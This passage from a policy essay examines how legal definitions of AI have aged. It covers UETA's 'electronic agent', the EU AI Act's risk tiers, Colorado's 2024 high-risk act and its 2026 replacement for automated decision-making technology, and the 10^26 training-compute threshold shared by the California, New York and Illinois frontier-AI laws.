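The definition also spread further than any AI definition has. Gabriel (2000), a member of the drafting committee, counted 23 states that had adopted the Act by December 2000. Proskauer reports that every state except New York now has, along with the District of Columbia. According to Whitaker (2001), in *ESIGN & the UETA*, Congress included the definition in the federal law on electronic signatures with only immaterial changes in wording. If the definition had become a bad fit, Congress and nearly fifty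 legislatures would have had to amend it. It is as persistent as a locked-in definition but still fits, so it is an example of useful stability.

The drafters foresaw the technology better than the disputes it might cause. If the office's agent misreads a message and orders 4,000 boxes, the manager may well deny having agreed to buy them. Under the comment on Section 14, the necessary intention comes from the way people program and use the machine. That is easy to apply to a program that reorders paper when the shelf is empty, but harder when the agent chose the seller, the quantity and the price. The Act leaves much of this to the ordinary law of contracts and mistakes. So the definition still covers the right systems, and the open questions are about the legal consequences for those systems' transactions.

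The two definitions aged differently mainly because Congress described the parts of a machine, while the uniform act describes what a program does without human review. Telemarketers could drop the number generator, but an AI agent that couldn't act without human review would no longer be useful as an agent.

But Congress could not simply have defined an autodialer by its function in the same way. "Dials without human intervention" would have covered predictive dialers, but also cellphones that send automatic replies, which the Supreme Court wanted to avoid. The uniform act's definition can be very broad because being covered by it does little harm. The act mostly confirms contracts that people are trying to make, so few of them have a reason to redesign their software to avoid being covered. Using an autodialer, by contrast, exposes the caller to liability of $1,500 a call. Legislators who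 attach audits or fines to an AI definition are in the same position as Congress in 1991, and wording as broad as "electronic agent" would impose those burdens on a great deal of ordinary software.

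## High-risk systems and consequential decisions

Legislators can define AI broadly without burdening ordinary software if they attach the heavy duties only to certain uses. A hiring tool then carries obligations that a music recommender doesn't, even if both run on the same model. The European Union chose this approach in 2021. Colorado adopted a version of it in 2024 and replaced it two years later.

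### The EU's tiers

Under the European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021, software counted as AI if its developers had used a technique listed in Annex I. The list had three groups: machine learning, methods based on logic and encoded knowledge, and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". The Commission could have updated the list without a new law, so the drafters had plainly considered that it might become outdated. But the immediate problem was that the list was too broad, since a great deal of ordinary software uses statistics or search. The member states' governments cut the third group in December 2022, and the final act has no list, relying instead on the OECD's word "infers".

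Most of the draft's duties depended on how a system would be used. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and regulated "high-risk" systems closely. Some high-risk systems were safety components of products that EU law already covered, such as medical devices. The rest were systems intended for uses listed in Annex III under eight headings: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The employment heading included software for "screening or filtering applications". Chatbot providers mostly had to make sure users were told they were dealing with a machine.

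Whether a system counted as high-risk depended on the purpose its provider intended, as shown in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. This worked for a résumé screener sold for hiring, but not for a language model offered for any task involving text. The model's developer hadn't named a high-risk purpose, so it could argue that the high-risk tier didn't apply. A company that used the model for hiring would take on the provider's duties, but it could hardly document training data it had never seen.

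EU governments were discussing general-purpose systems in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Their agreed position of December 2022 applied some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that might be put to a high-risk use. The European Parliament preferred separate duties for "foundation models". The final act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. It requires documentation for most of them and adds further duties for those that pose "systemic risk", which a compute threshold helps to identify. A company that redirects a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can still become its legal provider.

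The new technology exposed a gap in the use-based tier. Legislators filled it by adding a tier for models and kept Annex III's eight headings.

### Colorado's 2024 definition

The law firm Goodwin's analysis *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the 2024 act as modeled on the EU's framework but focused on a narrower risk, algorithmic discrimination. This term means unlawful treatment or effects that disfavor people because of their race, age, disability or another protected trait.

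The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classifies an AI system as high-risk if, "when deployed", it makes a consequential decision or is "a substantial factor" in making one. The bill separately defines "consequential decision" and "substantial factor".

A *consequential decision* has a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on the provision, denial, cost or terms of education, employment, a financial or lending service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or a legal service. Most of this definition comes from the state privacy laws, with "material" added.

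A *substantial factor* is one that assists in making the decision, is "capable of altering the outcome" and comes from an AI system. This is a lower bar than the name suggests. A software score that counts for 5% of an applicant's total is a substantial factor if it could change who gets the job. An earlier version, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024), was a single sentence with the first two elements. The final text added a clause that expressly includes any AI-generated recommendation "used as a basis" for the decision.

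Colorado's act also has two sets of exclusions, one of which covers systems intended to "perform a narrow procedural task" or to detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions. The EU's final act excludes both kinds of system in nearly the same words, and its text was public before Colorado's bill appeared.

The other set lists 18 technologies, from calculators and firewalls to spreadsheets and AI-enabled video games. The last entry covers chat interfaces that answer consumers' questions in natural language under a policy that prohibits discriminatory or harmful content. But all 18 exclusions apply "unless" the technology makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one, which repeats the definition of high-risk. Read literally, the list excludes nothing, because a spreadsheet that meets that definition loses the exclusion and any other spreadsheet doesn't need it. The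 list may have reassured companies, and a court could treat it as a sign of what legislators intended.

### Connecticut, Virginia and other states

Senator James Maroney's SB 2 appeared in Connecticut in February 2024, about two months before Colorado's bill, which is usually treated as the original. The two bills shared the terms "high-risk", "substantial factor" and "consequential decision". SB 2 passed Connecticut's Senate that April and died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. A new version passed the Senate in 2025 and died in the House again. As with the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that failed in its own state supplied much of the text enacted elsewhere. Connecticut later passed an AI law with duties for employers. According to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, employers there have had to disclose since October 1, 2026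 whether AI played a part in mass layoffs.

HB 2094, which Virginia's legislature passed in early 2025, kept "consequential decision", "substantial factor" and "perform a narrow procedural task". It also kept "material" before "legal", so the phrase probably reached Virginia through the AI bills rather than directly from the state's privacy law. But Virginia narrowed the high-risk tier. A system had to be "specifically intended to autonomously make" a consequential decision or be a substantial factor in one, and a substantial factor had to be the "principal basis" for the decision. In effect, the bill left out decisions that a person had meaningfully considered. The hospital recruiter in the earlier example, who reads the whole ranking before calling anyone, would have been covered in Colorado but probably not in Virginia.

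Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill in March 2025. He argued that it would reduce jobs and investment, burden small firms the most, and be too rigid for a fast-moving industry.

Texas made a similar change before its bill reached the governor. HB 1709, filed in December 2024, had a high-risk tier like Colorado's. In March 2025 its sponsor replaced it with HB 149, which later became law. HB 149 has no such tier and mainly prohibits certain intentional misuses of AI.

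Copying is easier to trace in the 2025 bills in New Mexico and Rhode Island. Their self-testing exception is almost the same as the one in Colorado's act and appears in the same place, inside the definition of "algorithmic discrimination". It therefore probably came from Colorado's act or another bill in the same family, not from the Lawyers' Committee's template. Neither state's bill became law.

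The states agreed on which decisions matter but differed mainly on how much the software has to contribute to them. The table lists four tests, from narrowest to broadest.

| Text | What the software's output has to be | What became of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, HB 2094 | The "principal basis" for the decision | Vetoed in March 2025 |
| California's ADMT rules | A replacement, or substantial replacement, for human decision-making | Compliance starts January 1, 2027 |
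| Colorado, 2026 | A "non-de minimis factor" that affects the outcome | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado, 2024 | A factor that assists and is "capable of altering the outcome" | Replaced in May 2026 |

### How Colorado replaced its law

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Senator Robert Rodriguez, its chief sponsor, introduced a rewrite in spring 2025, but it failed. In a special session that August, legislators again failed to agree on new text and only postponed the start date to June 30, 2026.

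A work group that Polis had formed then proposed a framework built on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), summarized in Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*. In April 2026, while legislators were still at work, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to stop enforcement of the old act. The attorney general agreed to hold off, and a federal court ordered that enforcement wait until 14 days after it ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) calls the order a temporary restraining order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) adds that both sides requested the order jointly and that it also covers any replacement passed in the same session.

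The replacement bill, SB 26-189, was introduced on May 1, passed the Senate on May 7 and the House on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops both the term "high-risk" and the definition of AI, and instead regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT). It defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that helps "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. The law's duties apply to ADMT used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. To meet that test, the output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

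| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Run a risk-management program | Deployers | Dropped |
| Assess the system's impact every year | Deployers | Dropped |
| Publish a summary of high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
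| Give deployers documentation | Developers | Developers, in less detail |
| Notify people before a decision | Deployers | Deployers, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explain an adverse decision | Deployers | Deployers, within 30 days |
| Offer human review | Deployers, "if technically feasible" | Deployers, if "commercially reasonable" |

(A deployer is a business that uses the system, such as an employer or a bank.)

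Davis Wright Tremaine calls the new law significantly narrower, while Goodwin notes that it covers more kinds of technology and removes exemptions for banks and credit unions. These descriptions are compatible because the law's duties are much lighter but apply to more organizations and more software.

The landlord's spreadsheet from the earlier hard cases automatically rejects every applicant who earns less than three times the rent. Under the 2024 act it probably wasn't AI, because it doesn't infer anything. The 2026 act excludes spreadsheets only if they "require human analysis" and don't use machine learning. This one rejects applicants without human analysis, so it is ADMT, and the landlord has to explain each rejection.

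At least on paper, the new "non-de minimis" test is slightly harder to meet than the 2024 act's "substantial factor" test, because a score now has to *affect* the outcome rather than just be *capable* of changing it. Goodwin also thinks "non-de minimis" may be the lower bar. That is true of the ordinary meaning of the words, but the 2024 act gave "substantial factor" an unusually weak definition.

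Companies may continue a practice even after the statute stops requiring it. The 2026 act divides fault between developers and deployers in discrimination suits under other Colorado laws, and it voids contracts that shift liability for a company's own conduct to the other party. Goodwin expects this to lead companies to do much of the testing that the old act required.

### The return of "substantial factor"

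The legislature let the attorney general clarify "materially influence" by regulation. In August 2026, the attorney general's office proposed two alternative standards, which Byte Back compares. Under Standard 1, an output would fall outside the law only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, it would fall outside if it is "not a substantial factor in the outcome". Standard 2 would restore the phrase "substantial factor", which legislators had removed in May, but without its 2024 definition.

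Standard 2 would exempt more companies. It considers whether the person making the decision analyzed other information, understood the subject and had the authority to decide differently. The attorney general's office published an interim draft of the rules on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says the draft adopts Standard 2.

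Crenshaw still objects to that draft's presumption that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. A company can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw also wants the rules to confirm that simple cutoffs, like the landlord's, fall outside the law.

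At the October 26 hearing, business groups complained about the short time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by January 1, the day the law takes effect. The lawsuit was still pending in October, and Mills reported that enforcement remained suspended.

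### One chatbot under both laws

Suppose a manager at a Denver company with 30 employees pastes 60 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks it to rank the applicants for a supervisor's job. The manager interviews the top eight and rejects the other 52 without reading their résumés. The chatbot's developer doesn't market it for hiring, and its terms of use forbid relying on it for employment decisions.

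**Under the 2024 act**, the chatbot is an AI system because it infers from the résumés how to rank them. The ranking is a substantial factor in an employment decision because it could change who gets the job, so the exclusion for chat interfaces does not apply. The chatbot is therefore a high-risk system "when deployed" this way.

The company would owe the applicants notice, reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal. Firms with fewer than 50 employees would be exempt from the risk-management program, the impact assessment and the public summary only if they used the system for purposes that its developer had disclosed as intended. This company used it for another purpose, so it would need all three. A small firm could therefore have lost the exemption by using a general tool instead of a specialized one.

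The developer's position is less clear. Because "high-risk" depends on what a system does once deployed, one manager's decision could arguably make the chatbot's maker the developer of a high-risk system. The developer's duty of care covered only "intended and contracted uses", but its duty to supply documentation was not limited in this way. The EU had faced much the same problem with general-purpose models three years earlier.

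Under the 2026 act, the chatbot is ADMT unless an exclusion applies, because it processes personal data and produces a ranking that guides a decision. Two exclusions come close to applying.

One covers a tool that someone uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information". It would have applied if the manager had asked for summaries and then read them all, but it doesn't cover ranking. This distinction is easy to apply but not entirely satisfying, because a summary that omits an applicant's main qualification can do as much damage as a low rank.

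The other is the new version of the exclusion for chat interfaces. It requires a policy against using the output in consequential decisions, which this chatbot has, but the technology also must not be "intended by a person to be used in a consequential decision". The manager is a person who intended that use, so the exclusion seems not to apply. A court could read "a person" as meaning only the seller, but then an employer could escape the law by breaking the chatbot's terms of use, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted.

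The ranking decided whose résumé the manager read, so it materially influenced the result. The company has to give notice beforehand and send explanations to the 52 rejected applicants, who can ask for corrections and human review. It doesn't need a risk-management program or an impact assessment. Its size no longer matters because Colorado's law applies to organizations of any size, while California's rules leave out many small businesses (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

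The developer probably has no disclosure duties, because these apply only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for such decisions. This is a sensible way to treat general-purpose systems, since it makes the employer responsible for how it used the chatbot and the developer responsible for the uses it offered it for.

But the employer then has no documentation from the developer to help it explain the chatbot's rankings. The August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), provides that a deployer violates the law if it can't accurately explain the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. The employer can ask the chatbot why it ranked someone 23rd, but the answer may not describe what produced the ranking. If the final rules keep this provision, cautious employers may avoid general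 chatbots for ranking and buy hiring products whose developers do owe them documentation.

Suppose instead that the manager reads all 60 résumés and chooses eight people before looking at the chatbot's ranking. Even if the two lists are unrelated, there is a 52/60 chance, or about 87%, that the chatbot also left any given rejected applicant out of its top eight. The interim draft would then presume material influence in most of the rejections, because most applicants are rejected under any method. Crenshaw is right that agreement between the manager and the software is poor evidence of influence. But the employer has the notes and records, so it is reasonable to make the employer produce them.

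The technology trade association CCIA (2026) asked for the opposite presumption, that general-purpose tools fall outside the law when a human keeps full authority over the decision. The manager in the original example had that authority but did not use it for 52 of the 60 applicants.

### What survived the replacement

On one reading, Colorado's high-risk tier is a definition that clearly did not lock in. The legislature had copied it in part from Europe and Connecticut, and many companies had begun to plan for it. Two years later, the statute no longer contained "high-risk", "substantial factor", the definition of AI or the most expensive duties.

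On another reading, mainly the label changed. The term "consequential decision" remains, as does the division between developers and deployers. Seven of the eight kinds of decision also remain, several in identical words, such as "employment or an employment opportunity". Legislators removed legal services and narrowed housing to buying or leasing a home in Colorado. Six of the seven also appeared in the failed Washington privacy bill of 2021. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page even uses the new label for the 2024 act, calling it the "Automated Decision-Making Technology Act".

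The list of excluded technologies survived too. The new law names 14, all from the old list of 18, and they are the same 14 that California's ADMT rules exclude. Colorado's drafters may have used California's list, or they may have reached the same 14 by moving fraud prevention, cybersecurity and chat interfaces to other clauses and dropping video games. They also corrected the boilerplate by removing the "unless" that had made the old exclusions empty. But they didn't catch every mistake, because the new act also lists spreadsheets, which are a technology, among the things that are not consequential decisions.

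The second reading describes the text more accurately, but it isn't evidence of lock-in. A definition counts as locked in only if it fits badly, and a list of jobs, homes, loans and medical care still names the decisions that people most need protection from. Legislators could and did edit the list. They replaced the duties, the label and the test for how much the software has to matter to the decision, which were the parts that had caused the most argument.

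### Cost, politics or ageing

Almost all the recorded pressure for change was about the burden on companies. Polis complained in 2024 of a "complex compliance regime". Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the revision to criticism that the act was burdensome, to industry resistance and to xAI's lawsuit. In a 2024 markup of the act, BSA, a software industry group, narrowed "high-risk" to depend on a system's intended purpose, which would have released many companies from the act's duties. National and international politics added to the pressure. Goodwin mentions President Trump's executive order against state AI laws and a May 2026 agreement among EU bodies to delay parts of the EU's own act.

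A few changes reflect newer technology. The 2026 act mentions "foundation models" and "large language models", which the old one didn't, and it more clearly excludes the chatbots and summarizing tools that had become common. The draft rules add duties for companies that build products on someone else's language model. But a short amendment could have made these changes. AI's progress between 2024 and 2026 didn't require the legislature to drop impact assessments, and the old definition of AI covered the newest models as well as it had covered earlier ones. Youngkin did cite the speed of change, but as a reason not to regulate this way at all rather than to write a better definition.

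Colorado's 2024 act never took effect, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a definition becomes outdated. Colorado was also an easy case for changing a definition. No court had interpreted the terms, and no other state had enacted the same tier, partly because of Youngkin's veto and Lamont's opposition. Colorado therefore didn't have to give up shared case law or coordinate with other states. The governor wanted changes from the day he signed the act, and Rodriguez sponsored both the original and the replacement. Agreeing on new wording still took two years, a failed rewrite and a special session.

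## The 10^26 training-compute threshold

The training threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations that defines a "frontier model" began as a temporary figure, but it has lasted longer than Colorado's "high-risk" tier, which the state dropped within two years of enacting it. President Biden put the threshold in an executive order in October 2023. California legislators had copied it into a bill by the time President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is now in three state laws, and members of Congress used it in two federal drafts in the summer of 2026.

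### What the number counts

A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training it. A standard estimate for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more. So a model with a trillion parameters, trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, uses

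6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26

operations and sits almost exactly on the line. In many recent models only some of the parameters are active for each token, and N then counts only those.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Biden's order had a separate reporting rule for computing clusters with a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. Training never reaches the theoretical speed, but at 40% of it such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. An outsider who knows roughly which chips a company used, and for how long, can therefore check the company's figure, though neither calculation measures what the model can do.

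### From a stopgap to three state laws

The order made companies report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) directs the Secretary of Commerce to define which models are covered and to update the definition regularly. The 10^26 threshold applied only "until such technical conditions are defined". Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, reports that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 at the time and finds no strong technical basis for the figure.

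California's SB 1047 used the same number in 2024, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that the compute threshold mirrored the order's and that the cost threshold was meant to exclude small companies. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a state agency would have set a new compute threshold from 2027, while the $100 million threshold stayed the same. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, whose final report of June 2025 became the basis for a milder bill.

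Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, in September 2025. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers must publish a short report with each release and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

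Late in the process, legislators narrowed the bill. According to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. A state agency now reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes. Biden's order and SB 1047 had each let an official replace the 10^26 threshold, but the law that passed kept the threshold without giving any official that power.

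New York's legislature passed its own frontier law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California acted. The act used the same compute figure, with some additions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating a "chapter amendment", a New York practice in which legislators revise a bill the governor has just signed. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

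The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals the original article and replaces it with California's definitions. It also borrows California's preamble. California's legislators had declared that their state was "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", and New York's legislators declared the same of New York. Both laws name "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI, though New York changed "climate science" to "climate modeling". The sentence that defines a frontier model has the same 22 words in both laws, which gives it a perfect alignment score of 66. New York left out one of California's findings, that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

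Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes all three laws as built on the same core template. The engrossed version of the bill, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also has the same 22 words. Its drafters took their definition of "artificial intelligence" from an existing Illinois law on digital voices and likenesses, but the borrowed clause on foundation models depends on the term "artificial intelligence model", which that version doesn't define. Drafters can create this kind of gap when they fit another state's clause into their own code, though a court could easily fill it.

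| Text | Compute line | Money test | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 version | 10^26, plus distilled models | Training cost above $100 million | Replaced in March 2026 |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Enacted |
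| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits start in 2028 |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million for any frontier duties | Partly reworked into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | 10^26 | None for the basic duties | Since revised; not enacted |

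Pham and colleagues found that few of the AI bills in their study closely resembled a template. In the frontier laws, however, legislators copied the definitions, the structure and, in New York, even the reasons for legislating, and all of it became law within ten months.

### How the line ages

The threshold can cover too many models over time and still miss some that matter. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to cross it, according to Maldonado. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful above it and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado attributes these projections to the research group Epoch AI. Growth from 30 to 200 would mean the number doubles about every 13 months.

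Cheaper computing is one reason to expect such growth. SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with $100 million, or $1 per 10^18 operations. If that price halved every two years (an assumption for illustration), a training run at the threshold would cost $25 million after four years, and many more companies could afford one.

Maldonado objects that a line meant for a handful of systems would then capture a couple of hundred. But that figure counts models, and most of the expensive duties fall on companies. Ten companies that each released five such models a year would produce 200 in four years without any new company coming under the law. A small developer that crosses the line must file a report listing items such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, which is not much of a burden. The growth in the number of models would matter more if another state later required audits based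 on the compute line alone.

Covering too little is the harder problem, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 takes

C(t) = 10^26 / r^t

operations t years later. Maldonado gives no rate, so the table uses three assumed ones.

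| Assumed yearly improvement | Operations needed after three years | Time until the capability takes only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 4 times | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |

Slightly more than three years have passed since the order, so even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could now match that capability with an eighth of the compute, well below the threshold.

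In *distillation*, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". Training a student with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold, and the student may gain much of the teacher's ability. Under the shared state text, a model's compute includes the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" of an earlier model. A compressed copy of a frontier model probably counts as a modification, but a student trained from scratch probably doesn't, so its developer can release it without the report that the teacher required.

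Developers can also use the compute later, when the model answers questions, and it then doesn't count toward the threshold. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs about a hundred times as many and may solve a much harder problem. The laws do count reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, so they include part of the compute used to develop reasoning models.

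Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training a model with that ability takes less compute. If the danger comes from new abilities that nobody has had time to study, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. SB 53 reflects both ideas. Its definition of catastrophic risk names particular harms, which don't change from year to year, but its yearly review is supposed to keep the definition of "frontier model" in step with the most advanced models. People who agree that 10^26 is out of date may therefore disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

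### What New York gave up

New York's original text would have dealt with some of these problems. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that a model above 10^26 operations also had to cost more than $100 million in compute to be covered. Maldonado notes that the act also covered distilled models, and that the March 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's language.

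A compute threshold can cover too many models or too few, and the two provisions corrected for these errors. The cost floor would have raised the effective threshold as computing got cheaper. If the price of 10^26 operations halved to $50 million, a developer would have to use twice as many before the law applied. The clause on distilled models would have covered a small model trained on the outputs of a large one. But the act applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, so a newcomer that cheaply distilled a rival's model would still have been exempt.

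New York's switch from a spending test to a revenue test also reduced the duties of well-funded laboratories that have no revenue. Suppose a laboratory has raised $5 billion from investors, sells nothing and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Under the original act, the full set of duties would have applied once it had spent $100 million on compute. Under the shared text, it doesn't need a safety framework because it has no revenue, and it doesn't need a release report until it releases something. It must still report critical safety incidents.

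The old text had weaknesses too. Outsiders can't easily check what a company paid for computing, and a company that owns its chips has to estimate a market price. The revenue test also partly replaces the cost floor, since it spares small developers the heaviest duties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that several important provisions of the original survived.

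Still, this is the clearest case so far of a state giving up wording it had written itself to match another state's. It also complicates the claim that copied definitions are hard to change. New York replaced its definition about three months after the governor signed it. The procedure was not a major obstacle when the governor and legislators agreed on the change, which brought New York's definition closer to the common text.

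### The case for a crude first filter

A compute threshold may be a good way to decide which models deserve a closer look, though it is a poor measure of danger. Under SB 53, the yearly review should favor definitions that are simple, that let developers tell before training whether they are covered, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on all three criteria. Developers choose the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so they can estimate compute in advance, and outsiders can roughly check it from the hardware used.

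Capability tests measure something closer to the danger than training compute does, but developers can't run them before a model is trained. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Trump's order of June 2, 2026 leaves "covered frontier model" to be defined by classified benchmarks of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. Such benchmarks could cover a small, dangerous model that falls below any compute threshold, but because they are classified, the public can't apply them. These drawbacks are tolerable in a voluntary program like this one but would be more serious in a state law with fines of up to $1 million or $3 million.

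The EU combines the two approaches. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier estimate would reach that threshold after 1.67 trillion tokens. But a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can amend the threshold. The American states use revenue as their second test, which indicates whether a company can afford the duties but not whether its model is dangerous.

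How well the 10^26 threshold fits in 2026 depends on which danger it is meant to cover. A handful of models exceed it, which is about what the drafters wanted, so by that standard the definition still works. But it leaves out distilled and more efficient models that fall below it, and there is little public evidence of how many of those could contribute to a catastrophe. The case that the number is already locked in therefore rests mostly on projections.

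### "Reverse federalism" and the ratchet

The AI companies helped the shared text spread. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer calls the company's strategy "reverse federalism" (Lehane, 2026). Without a federal law, states pass laws that mirror one another until they add up to "a de facto national standard", which Congress can then adopt. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy*, drawing on reporting by Politico, describes a state-by-state lobbying effort that went from California to New York and then Illinois.

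Lehane names the elements that states should share: safety frameworks with public risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. The list doesn't include the definition of a frontier model, although the listed elements depend on it. Lehane also warns against "policy creep", meaning extra provisions that would turn the common standard back into a patchwork. Lowering the threshold or restoring New York's clause on distilled models might well count as policy creep.

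Another theory is that the state laws work as a ratchet, with each state keeping what the last one enacted and adding to it. Some read Anthropic's record this way. The company supported SB 53 in California, and Gizmodo reports that it backed an Illinois bill competing with the one OpenAI had endorsed. This is weak evidence of a plan, because a competing bill is not necessarily stricter, and a company may have several reasons to prefer it.

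The laws have become stricter, whatever the companies intended. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The maximum penalty rose from $1 million in California to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states. Audit requirements have changed the most. California's legislators removed them from SB 53 in September 2025. Illinois made audits mandatory the following July, and within days Lehane listed them among the essentials of a national standard. By early December 2026, the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

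The definition stayed the same throughout, which is the aim of reverse federalism. A fixed definition also helps a ratchet work smoothly, because legislators who accept the existing definition of who is covered need only debate the duties. A state could also tighten the threshold, but none of the three has done so.

One state could have a large effect by changing its threshold. As Crowell & Moring point out, each law reaches any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which in practice means every major developer. If New York lowered its threshold to 10^25, developers between the old and new thresholds would have to publish safety frameworks or release reports that anyone in the country could read. If New York raised it to 10^27, developers in between would still owe much the same documents to California and Illinois. A single state can therefore correct a definition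 that covers too little, but all three would have to change a definition that covers too much before the burden on developers ended.

This makes the more worrying kind of misfit easier to fix than one would expect from the slow, state-by-state model of lock-in. It also explains why companies care so much about mirrored laws, since each new state that legislates on the subject could lower the threshold for everyone.

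### What preemption would do to the shared text

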